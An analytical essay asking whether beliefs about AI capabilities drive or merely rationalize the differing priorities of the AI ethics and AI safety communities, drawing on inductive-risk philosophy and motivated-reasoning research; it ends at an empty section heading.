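# Do beliefs about AI capabilities drive or rationalize the priorities of AI ethics and AI safety?

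## The two camps and the question

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research and advocacy that study how artificial intelligence can harm people and how to prevent it. The AI ethics camp prioritizes the harms that AI systems and the companies behind them cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. The AI safety camp prioritizes the catastrophes that far more capable systems might cause, including humanity losing control of them. People in AI ethics also often doubt claims of fast progress in AI, while people in AI safety mostly expect it.

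Nobody has settled why these differences go together. Perhaps people base their priorities on what they believe AI can do. Or perhaps their priorities come from politics, moral conviction or their social circles, and their beliefs about AI follow from those priorities.

### What each camp works on

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference between the fields mostly one of emphasis. AI ethics, in his account, covers biased systems and their effect on social justice, the threat deepfakes pose to democracy, intellectual property, privacy, and the energy used to train and run AI. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) gives a typical example, a facial recognition or hiring system that repeats prejudices in its training data.

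The ethics camp grew out of research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) dates the camp's two main academic conferences, on "AI, Ethics, and Society" and on "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency", to 2018. One of the camp's best-known figures is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until she left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models.

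Häggström describes AI safety as dealing mainly with what happens once AI becomes broad and powerful enough to rival humanity for control. He rests the case for worry on three claims, the first two about capabilities: that a machine could be vastly better than humans at whatever taking over the world requires, that developers could build one in the not-too-distant future, and that such a machine may pursue its own goals at humanity's expense unless its makers take great care over what those goals are. Researchers call that last task alignment.

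The safety camp has roots in mid-twentieth-century work on controlling machines. Its present members come largely from the rationalists, an online movement devoted to better reasoning, and the effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their resources. The first version of the Bristow paper, *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), names both communities. The camp has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its work appears as preprints and blog posts. By the time the field became widely known, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the camp's most insistent early voice, had been warning for more than twenty years that AI could kill everyone.

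Both camps had their commitments before language models could do much. This is only weak evidence that priorities precede beliefs, because someone who concluded in 2005 that superhuman machines were coming would also have joined the safety camp early.

Writers used to call the camps "near-term" and "long-term". Häggström wants to drop those labels because they imply a timeline. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, usually the year by which the forecaster gives it a 50% chance. As late as 2021, such forecasts tended to be decades away. By 2024, many people in and around the leading laboratories were forecasting less than ten years, and it makes little sense to call something "long-term" if one expects it this decade. "Ethics" and "safety" don't imply a date, though they are imperfect names too. What people owe to future generations is an ethical question, and a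 biased policing system is a safety problem for the people it picks out, as Bristow and his co-authors point out.

### How the quarrel became public

The two camps were hostile to each other before the public knew about it. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) already described one side calling long-term concerns an overblown distraction, and some on the other side answering that long-term problems were far larger than any present ones.

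The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said that "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" sound like synonyms to an outsider, but that he had had to learn they are "two communities that despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in the Monty Python film. He added that the ethics people are almost all on the political left, while the alignment people are often centrists or libertarians. This was a newcomer's impression, not based on a count. Häggström, who retells the story, finds the quip overly pointed but truer than one might wish.

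The dispute reached the wider public in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. The institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, was among the most vocal in calling for regulation of AI, Fortune (2023) reported. The letter's argument began with the claim that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". The signatories then asked whether people should let machines flood the news with untruth, automate away all the jobs, and perhaps one day outnumber and replace humans. The pause would not have applied to other AI research or to products already on the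 market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). More than 2,000 people signed within days, among them Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the count has since passed 31,000.

The letter drew objections from the ethics camp, although much of it should have pleased them. The signatories asked for new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm, and their first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that Gebru had co-written on the harms of large language models. Her co-author Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Mitchell, Gebru and their co-authors also replied jointly through the DAIR Institute (2023) that the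 harms worth regulating were already here.

The exchange also shows how hard the question is to answer. The signatories paired a claim about AI capabilities with a priority, and their critics rejected both together. Outsiders cannot tell which rejection came first, or whether either depended on the other.

The camps fight most visibly over attention and money. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to stop talking, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He says openly that his sympathies are with AI safety, which should count for something in weighing this finding. Bristow and colleagues record that safety advocates have brushed off the ethics camp's concerns as "pet issues", which dismisses them without asking anyone to be quiet. It is unclear whether attention to one field takes attention and resources from the other. Häggström cites two preliminary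 studies. In one, AI ethics gained attention and resources after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety became more willing to support work on AI ethics. He treats neither as conclusive.

The fight hardly appears in research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to rate how far each one engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, only 32 papers as trying to discredit the other side, and 59 as trying to build common ground. Most researchers therefore probably ignore the other field, though "despise" may fit the people who write open letters and posts.

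### The standard view

The usual explanation of the split is that the camps disagree about facts. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave an early and careful account of it. Their complaint was that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate choices about what to study:

- Capabilities: the effects of current AI systems, or those of much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future.
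- Certainty: problems that researchers understand fairly well, or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: problems of every size, or mainly those that might be very large.

Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, a researcher might ask whether the injustices of today's algorithms will lead to irreversible inequality, which combines current capabilities with long-term impacts. Capabilities and impacts concern time, while certainty and extremity, on their reading, have more to do with motive, since they are reasons to pick one problem over another.

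Prunkl and Whittlestone then ask why people choose differently, and separate normative from empirical disagreement. Normative disagreements are about what matters, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people not yet born, or whether the worst off should come first. Someone who puts the worst off first will probably work on AI and social justice whatever they think about extreme risks. Empirical disagreements are about how the world is or will be. Preparing for very fast progress is urgent if it is likely in the next few years, but if progress will be slow, there is time to deal with today's problems first. They write that much of the disagreement over whether to worry about advanced AI "seems to turn on" whether large advances in capability are possible any time soon.

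*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* likewise called the likelihood of out-of-control AI "arguably the main difference" between the camps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how experts argue about AI risk, classes disputes over existential risk as causal and predictive: the disputants disagree about where AI is heading and what it will cause, but mostly agree about which outcomes would be bad. Its example, though, is a dispute between the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks the problem of control is unsolvable. LeCun does not belong to the ethics camp, and Häggström counts him among those who want AI to go faster. The study is therefore better evidence about arguments over extinction than about the split between ethics and safety.

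The standard view is less well supported than its popularity suggests. Prunkl and Whittlestone offered it as an impression, citing two collections of views on AI. They also suggested that the tension between working on extreme problems and working on problems that are certain to occur is "perhaps a central driver". And they described a case where disagreement about dates was a distraction. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone judged that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem at that time.

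Bristow and his co-authors also weakened their claim. Their September 2024 revision called the likelihood of uncontrollable AI "one of the root differences" and added a difference in values that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of catastrophe. They described the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people including those not yet born, and the ethics agenda as giving priority to people who carry the heaviest burdens now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) similarly describes one camp as treating alignment as a problem of control and the other as treating it as a problem of justice. The camps could disagree in this way even if they fully agreed about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

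### The suspicion, and four terms

Another, less charitable explanation is that each camp's priorities came first and shaped its beliefs about AI progress. People suspect that members of the ethics camp had already decided on political grounds that present injustice deserves the attention, and that they dismiss the prospect of fast progress because a dangerous superintelligence would compete for that attention. People also suspect that members of the safety camp already wanted to work on a grand technical problem with the whole human future at stake, and that they believe in fast progress because it makes their work the most important there is.

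In this report, a *capability belief* is a belief about what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by a given date, such as "Chatbots only recombine their training text" or "AI will do most office work by 2035". A *priority* is what a person or group thinks should get attention, money and regulation first. People show their priorities in what they say or in what they work on, and the two do not always match.

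A capability belief *drives* a priority if changing the belief would change the priority. For example, someone who packs an umbrella because rain is forecast, and would leave it at home otherwise, is driven by her belief about the weather. A capability belief *rationalizes* a priority if the person adopted or kept the belief because it supports a priority they already held. For example, a man who doesn't want to go on the family hike might say that it is bound to rain, then use a sore knee as his excuse when the sky clears.

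The man isn't necessarily lying, since he may have convinced himself that it will rain, and he may be right. Why someone holds a belief is a separate question from whether it is true, but people often confuse the two when they argue about AI in public. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay from autumn 2026, complains that people treat warnings of extinction as either correct or a cynical ploy, and forget that a warning can be sincere and wrong.

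### Why two camps, and why the answer matters

There are more than two camps. Bristow and his co-authors call the binary false because the groups overlap, disagree internally, and support many of the same policies, and because many people fit neither. Texas Public Radio published a guide in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. It puts accelerationists and the tech right in one entry and has separate entries for the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethics, and people who see AI as a normal technology.

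The simplification is still useful for this question. Both camps think AI is doing or will do serious harm and that companies need restraining, so general attitudes toward regulation cannot explain why they differ. But we have to define the camps by their priorities alone. If doubting fast progress were part of what made someone an AI ethicist, beliefs and priorities would match by definition, and we could not learn from the match which produced the other.

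Bristow and his co-authors advise the camps to test their contested claims empirically wherever they can, because reliable evidence leaves less room for disagreement. That is good advice if capability beliefs drive priorities, since better measurements of what AI can do, or a few more years of watching it, should bring the camps closer together. If the beliefs mostly rationalize priorities, or if the camps differ in what they value, the same evidence could accumulate for years without narrowing the split much. In that case, people who want the camps to cooperate would do better to argue openly about values and bargain over budgets, or, as the paper also suggests, to give separate departments responsibility for separate harms.

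## Five explanations and what each predicts

At least five explanations could account for why doubt about AI capabilities goes with ethics priorities and confidence goes with safety priorities:

- Belief drives priority: people judge how capable AI will become and choose what to work on accordingly.
- Commitment selects belief: people already care about a cause and adopt the capability beliefs that suit it.
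- Sorting: people join the camp whose members already think as they do, so each camp looks uniform although nobody has changed their mind.
- Different thresholds: people may agree on how likely a claim is, but need different amounts of evidence before they act on it, because they weigh the possible mistakes differently.
- Different sources: people trust different reports about what AI can do.

Only someone who says that commitment selects belief is accusing anybody of reasoning badly.

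### Belief, commitment, sorting and trust

If beliefs drive priorities, people's work follows from their forecasts. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once said that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars: nobody has set foot there, so nobody can work on the problem productively. If that is his reason, he would start to worry once advanced AI was close enough to work on. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who quote him, point out that he also doubts whether early work on such problems achieves anything, which is not a belief about AI capabilities. And someone who puts the worst off first doesn't need a forecast to work on present harms. Forecasts could therefore drive the priorities of some people in a camp but not others.

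The reasons people give in public mostly fit this explanation. *Why They Disagree* used language models to extract arguments about AI risk from eight years of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and to find where optimists and pessimists disagree. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements concerned what causes what, 25.7% concerned forecasts, 19.0% concerned present facts, and only 11.1% concerned values. But the study compared optimists with pessimists, not AI ethics with AI safety, and it analysed only the reasoning that speakers expressed. Someone who had adopted a forecast to suit a cause would still give the forecast as her reason.

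People who let their commitments select their beliefs are engaging in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. Suppose an AI ethicist reads that a language model has passed a difficult exam, and asks whether the questions were in its training data. She then reads that the same model failed at simple arithmetic, and repeats this without questioning it. A safety researcher might question the failure and repeat the exam result. Such questions are reasonable, but asking them only about unwelcome results is biased. Psychologists have looked for this bias in experiments, but it is difficult to distinguish from honest disagreement.

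Stories about motives are also too easy to make up. If ethicists were known for expecting fast progress instead of doubting it, critics could accuse them of expecting it because more capable surveillance makes their cause more urgent. An explanation that would have fit the opposite facts equally well gets little support from the actual ones, so we need evidence that a particular motive changed a particular belief.

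Sorting can produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 50 of 100 students expect fast progress in AI. Of those 50, 40 join a safety group and 10 join an ethics group. Of the other 50, 10 join the safety group and 40 join the ethics group. Believers in fast progress then make up 80% of the safety group and 20% of the ethics group. Hiring and funding can have the same effect if employers and donors choose people who share their outlook. Departures can too, if members who change their minds leave.

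Sorting overlaps with the explanation that beliefs drive priorities, because these students' forecasts did influence which group they joined. But a forecast that led someone to join a group at 22 may not be why she is still there at 35. By then she has colleagues, skills and a salary, and she might stay even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

Finally, people may trust different sources. Hardly anyone can check most claims about AI capabilities themselves, so people rely on company announcements, independent testers, academic critics or journalists. A person who thinks AI companies exaggerate to attract investors will discount their results, while someone who knows and respects the engineers won't. Both can reason carefully from what they believe and reach very different conclusions. Their trust may come from a source's record of being right, but if it comes from politics or friendship,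 the commitment explanation applies here too.

### How values can set the threshold

People sometimes have good reason to demand different amounts of evidence for a claim. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

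The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) retells his account, in which a scientist has to decide how bad each mistake would be before she can choose a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses.

Douglas's main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. If researchers set a stricter standard for statistical significance, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects, and a laxer standard does the reverse. They can reduce both kinds of error only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

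This gives values a real but limited role. Douglas agrees with Hempel that values have no direct place in the argument for what is true. A common chemical is no more likely to cause cancer because it would be terrible if it did. Values can also legitimately influence which questions scientists study. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) explains that even the ideal of value-free science allows this, and forbids only letting non-scientific values influence the assessment of evidence. So an AI ethicist breaks no rule of science by studying discrimination because of her politics, but she would if she let her politics decide how she assessed the evidence about AI progress.

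Here, "accepting" the claim that AI systems will be able to do AI research without human help by 2035 means treating it as true when deciding where attention, money and regulation should go first. If people wrongly accept it, they spend years preparing for a capability that doesn't arrive, while discriminatory systems go unchecked. If they wrongly reject it, nobody is ready when AI systems can do this research.

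Let *A* be the cost of wrongly accepting the claim, *R* the cost of wrongly rejecting it, and *p* the probability that it is true. For simplicity, correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting is then (1 − *p*) × *A*, and the expected cost of rejecting is *p* × *R*. Accepting is the better choice when *p* × *R* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which works out as:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

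Suppose one reader, Ruth, thinks the two mistakes are equally bad and rates the harm of each at 10. Her threshold is 10 / (10 + 10), or 50%. Another reader, Daniel, also rates the harm of wrongly accepting at 10, but he rates the harm of wrongly rejecting at 190 because he counts all the future generations who would never live if humanity lost control. His threshold is 10 / (10 + 190), or 5%.

Suppose Daniel and Ruth read the same evidence and both conclude that the claim is 20% likely. Daniel says "We have to prepare for this", and Ruth says "This is a distraction". Their forecasts are identical, but a listener would assume that they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

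The numbers are invented, and real judgments of how bad an error would be are harder to separate from beliefs. Ruth might think that wrongly rejecting the claim would do little harm because she expects people to notice the problem and fix it in time, which is a prediction rather than a value. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree on this point in *Why They Disagree*. LeCun thinks countermeasures can contain AI's dangers, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

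AI safety arguments often combine a low threshold with an ordinary belief about capabilities. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes a 2021 essay by Alex Flint in four steps: highly capable AI is likely this century, rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, profit-driven and uncoordinated deployment adds to the risk, and so the prudent course is to take precautions. The last step depends on how bad a mistake would be. The first is a forecast, which someone could reject while agreeing with Flint about the value of human survival.

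People with different thresholds may not be able to wait safely for better evidence. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect ways of gathering evidence about the danger typically require building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if it exists. How risky it is to wait therefore depends on how dangerous powerful AI is, which is the question in dispute.

### Should experts only report probabilities?

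Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued against Rudner that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject it themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can't suit them both, but if the scientist gives them a probability, each can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong. Likewise, Ruth and Daniel can each use a forecast of "20% by 2035" in a way that neither can use "It's coming" or "It's hype."

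Rudner anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which requires deciding that her evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws and don't attach a probability to them.

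Douglas replies, more practically, that scientists share responsibility for the predictable results of being wrong, because people act on what they say. Before they reach any probability, scientists also make many judgement calls about which method to use, which data to count as sound and how to interpret the results. A politician who receives only the final number can't see or correct for those decisions.

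This second point matters a good deal for AI because testers must decide whether a half-right answer counts as a success, and whether a correct one shows reasoning or only memory. A tester worried about hype may decide doubtful cases against the model, while one worried about missing a danger may decide them in its favour. After enough of these decisions, Ruth and Daniel would no longer agree on 20%.

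*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends the argument from inductive risk to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and concludes that social and political values should influence which definition people adopt. With different definitions, two people who expect the same machines could give different dates for AGI, so anyone comparing forecasts has to check that the forecasters mean the same thing.

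These replies don't undermine Jeffrey's distinction between believing and acting. He illustrates it with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates defends the search for knowledge against the suspicion that it is hopeless. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort wasted by a failed search, searching is rational even when the chance of success is only 0.001. But this reasoning would justify only searching, not believing that the search will succeed.

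Daniel likewise has good reason to prepare for AI that does its own research, but no reason to tell people it will arrive. If he starts saying so because preparation matters to him, he has moved from a low threshold to motivated reasoning. Ruth does the same if she goes from "20% is not enough to push aside present harms" to "It will never happen".

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead us to expect different things if we watch people over time.

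| Explanation | Correlation between belief and priority | After a capability surprise | Among converts | When timelines lengthen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief drives priority | Strong | Doubters raise their forecasts, then move towards catastrophic risk | The forecast changes before the priority | Safety people move towards present harms |
| Commitment selects belief | Strong, especially among the most committed | Doubters explain the result away, or find a new reason for the same priority | The cause or social circle changes before the forecast | Safety people dispute the news, or find a new reason for the same priority |
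| Sorting | Strong between camps, and already present when people join | People who change their forecasts change camps, while the camps' averages barely move | The forecast changes, then the person leaves | Fewer newcomers choose safety, and some members leave |
| Different thresholds | Strong for verdicts, weak or absent for stated probabilities | Everyone's probability rises, but only people whose threshold it crosses change priority | The priority can change with no change in forecast | People with very low thresholds hardly change priority |
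| Different sources | Strong, and in line with whom people trust | People update when they see the result themselves or a source they trust confirms it | Trust in a source changes before the forecast | People update when their own sources do |

All five explanations predict a correlation between beliefs about AI capabilities and priorities, so finding one does little to distinguish them. The correlation becomes useful when researchers ask for probabilities instead of verdicts. If the camps differed only in their thresholds, they would give similar probabilities, so a large gap between their forecasts means they also differ in some other way.

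A capability surprise is more informative, but mainly about the people who did not want it. A safety researcher who raises her forecast after a breakthrough may be following the evidence, or she may welcome it because it supports her priority. A period when progress stalls is a harder test for her. If her forecast was driving her priority, she should feel less urgency if she thought in 2025 that dangerous AI would arrive by 2030 and now expects it in 2060. The hard test for the ethics camp comes when AI does something that members of the camp had said it would not do.

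People who keep their priorities after such a surprise aren't necessarily rationalizing. Consider an ethics researcher who said that AI would never write working software, and who continues to study discriminatory hiring after it does. She may never have based her priority on that claim. Her probability that AI will soon do its own research may have risen from 5% to 30% and still be too low to change her priority, or she may distrust the reports. Rationalization becomes more likely if she used to give the claim as her main reason, now admits it was false, and has a new reason for the same conclusion. What people said beforehand would change their minds is therefore much better evidence than the explanations they give afterwards.

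To detect sorting, researchers have to follow individuals. Suppose that ten ethics researchers become convinced that AI will progress quickly and move to safety organizations. Their forecasts changed before their priorities did, as we would expect if belief drives priority. But the average forecast in the ethics camp stays the same or falls, so in a survey of the camp, its members would seem unwilling to change their minds.

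Converts can show whether beliefs or priorities changed first, though their own accounts may be unreliable. "I looked at the evidence" is a more respectable explanation than "All my friends had moved", and a convert may sincerely remember the evidence as the reason. Dated forecasts, posts and job changes are better evidence than memory.

Several explanations can be true at once, even of the same person. For example, a student might join a safety group because she expects fast progress, make friends there, read what they read, and after ten years find it painful to doubt that progress will be fast. Her belief would have shaped her priority at the start, with trust and commitment later helping to keep the belief in place.

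We should ask how large a share of the split each explanation accounts for. The ideal experiment for testing whether belief drives priority would give everyone in one camp the other camp's forecasts and change nothing else about them. If 30 people in 100 then changed their priorities, belief would be driving the priorities of those 30. The other 70 might have kept theirs because of their values, thresholds or loyalties. Nobody can run this experiment, but real surprises about AI capabilities come close to it for people who accept the news. The shares need not add up to 100%, because some people may need two causes together, such as a new forecast and a friend in the other camp.

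### Why a motive does not show that a belief is false

Even if someone proved that every safety researcher expects fast progress because it makes their work feel important, it would not follow that progress will be slow. Inferring that would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by where it came from when its origin has no bearing on its truth. Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that whether the cat is on the mat depends on the cat, not on why someone thinks it is there.

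Klement allows some exceptions, but mostly for origins that support a belief. If a belief comes from a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, its origin is good evidence that it is true. But coming from an unreliable process does not make a belief likely to be false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. To conclude that a belief is probably false, we would need to know that its source is wrong more often than right, and Klement sees little reason to think that wishful thinking is that bad. So if we lose confidence in the safety camp's motives, we should go back to whatever the remaining evidence supports, not conclude that AI has stalled. The same applies if we decide that ethicists doubt fast progress for political reasons.

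Motives matter more when we are relying on a person's word. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* gives the example of a defence lawyer who tells the court that a witness cheated on her taxes. The lawyer commits no fallacy, because the jury has to decide whether to trust the witness. If the witness had offered an argument instead, the jury could have assessed it without knowing anything about her. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *The Genetic Fallacy* about the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't check its analysis, but we trust its moves because we understand the process that produces them.

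Most people are in this position with AI forecasts. An expert's forecast is useful to them only if she would have made a different one had the evidence been different. If she would have predicted fast progress whatever the evidence, they learn nothing from her prediction, even if it turns out to be right.

The same applies to appeals to numbers, such as the argument that fast progress is probably coming because so many AI researchers expect it. This argument assumes that evidence of progress best explains the researchers' belief. Klement shows that this kind of inference can be sound, but that anyone with a better explanation of the belief can challenge it. So it is fair to reply that people who already expect fast progress are the ones who go into the field. That reply weakens the appeal to numbers but not any direct evidence of progress.

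Many disputes about AI mix arguments with testimony. When a company reports that its unreleased model passed a difficult test, outsiders have to take its word, and they can reasonably ask what it gains from being believed. Once they can run the model themselves, the company's motives matter much less.

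## How to tell motivated reasoning from honest disagreement

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people believe what they want to believe. They have found some evidence that people do, but mostly by asking ordinary Americans about American politics. Few of their experiments can distinguish someone who distorts the evidence from someone who reasons well but started with different beliefs.

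### The limits of wishful belief

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer and so tends to use the memories and rules of thumb most likely to lead to it.

Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. For example, a student who wants to think she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures, and invent a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she could have built the opposite case from other memories. But if someone gives her strong arguments that she will do badly, she will often have to accept them.

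On this account, people have more room for wishful thinking when the evidence is ambiguous. Someone who has just watched a language model write a working program can't easily deny that it can. But to predict whether AI will do most office work by 2035, she has to judge how closely tests resemble real jobs and how long present trends will last, and an intelligent person can make a reasonable case for 2030 or 2060. So if motives influence beliefs about AI capabilities in either camp, they probably influence forecasts and interpretations more than beliefs that are easy to check.

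Wanting to be accurate can reduce bias, within limits. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, but in some of these studies the expectation helped only if they had it before they saw the evidence. In another, it made people more easily swayed by irrelevant details. AI researchers often defend their forecasts in public, which ought to make them more careful, though probably less so when their audience already agrees with them.

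Kunda also described an objection from the 1970s that had badly damaged earlier research. Critics pointed out that they could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without motives. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed. The same objection applies to many experiments psychologists have run since.

### Motivated numeracy

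Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked whether people who are good with numbers are less prone to political bias. In spring 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a numeracy test, then showed them the results of an invented experiment. Some read about a cream for skin rashes, and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They also swapped the column headings in the results table, so the same four numbers showed the cream or the ban working for some readers and backfiring for others.

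The table was difficult to read correctly, and 59% of people in the experiment by Kahan and colleagues gave the wrong answer. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a numerical example of the problem. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75, while among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people see that 223 is more than 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the figures favour gun control.

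When the table was about skin cream, more numerate people did better and politics made no difference. When it was about guns, people were more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics. This gap was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy scores and 45 points among people with high scores. The 20-point difference had a margin of error of 16 points, so the estimate was imprecise.

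Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people had used their skill selectively, doing the harder calculation and finding the right answer only when the quick answer was unwelcome. When they liked the quick answer, they stopped there and were wrong as often as nearly everyone else. The researchers thought this made sense for the individual. A citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but if it differs from her friends' opinion she may lose their trust. They added that this pressure is rare, because few factual questions ever become signs of membership in a group.

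This would be a problem for both AI camps, since more skilled researchers would also be better at defending their own side. But the finding has not held up well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with publicly preregistered methods and predictions, and did not clearly reproduce the finding. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists six failed replications, three with mixed results, including that one, and one success, in Australia. One failure it lists, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019), tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and found no greater polarization among the highly numerate.

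The original researchers suggested that some replications failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original authors agreed was suitable. Each person saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. Numeracy helped people find the right answer just as much when it was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the original topic, politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate. This is the opposite of the original pattern, although the contrast could have been chance.

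The simpler bias still appeared in this sample, where people were 9.3 points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. The gap was still 8.1 points after Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for what people already believed about the policy. This is fairly good evidence that political identity distorts how people read data, but there is little reason to think that cleverness makes the distortion worse.

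AI researchers differ from these participants in ways that could matter. On the Cultural Cognition Project's website, Kahan doubts that many people define themselves by their politics, and treats political outlook only as a rough guide to the groups they care about. A researcher's camp may matter more to her than a party matters to most voters, because it contains her colleagues and perhaps her employer. But she may spend ten years on the wrong problem if she is wrong about AI, whereas a voter loses nothing by being wrong about gun control. Expertise doesn't guarantee that she will judge the evidence fairly. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan said some researchers have found expert scientists judging evidence by whether they liked its conclusion.

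### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedies. Campbell and Kay (2014) reported four studies of this in *Solution Aversion*. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014). The first three studies found that Republicans' scepticism about environmental science may come partly from a conflict between their values and the usual remedies. The fourth, about crime, found the same tendency among supporters of gun control. Liberals worried more about violent intruders when they heard that gun control would reduce such violence than when they heard that it would increase it, according to Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014).

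This could plausibly happen with AI, because people often make a claim about capabilities and propose a remedy at the same time, as in the 2023 open letter. A reader who thought a pause on training would distract from present harms might have found the letter's claim about capabilities harder to believe for that reason. Similarly, a safety researcher might resist evidence that progress is slowing if the person presenting it wants to move the researcher's funding to work on discrimination.

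But an honest reader could react the same way, because she can infer something about a writer from the remedy he proposes. A liberal who reads that gun control causes violent break-ins may suspect that the writer is a lobbyist who has also exaggerated the number of break-ins. That judgment about his reliability may well be correct.

Readers may doubt a report because of what they infer about its author from the remedy it proposes. An experiment could rule this out by giving everyone the same report on what a model can do, then drawing the remedy by lottery in front of them. Suppose ethics researchers believed the report less when the lottery produced a pause on training than when it produced legal liability for discriminatory systems. Their dislike of the pause would be the likelier explanation, since a random draw reveals nothing about the report's author.

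### Why unbiased people can look biased

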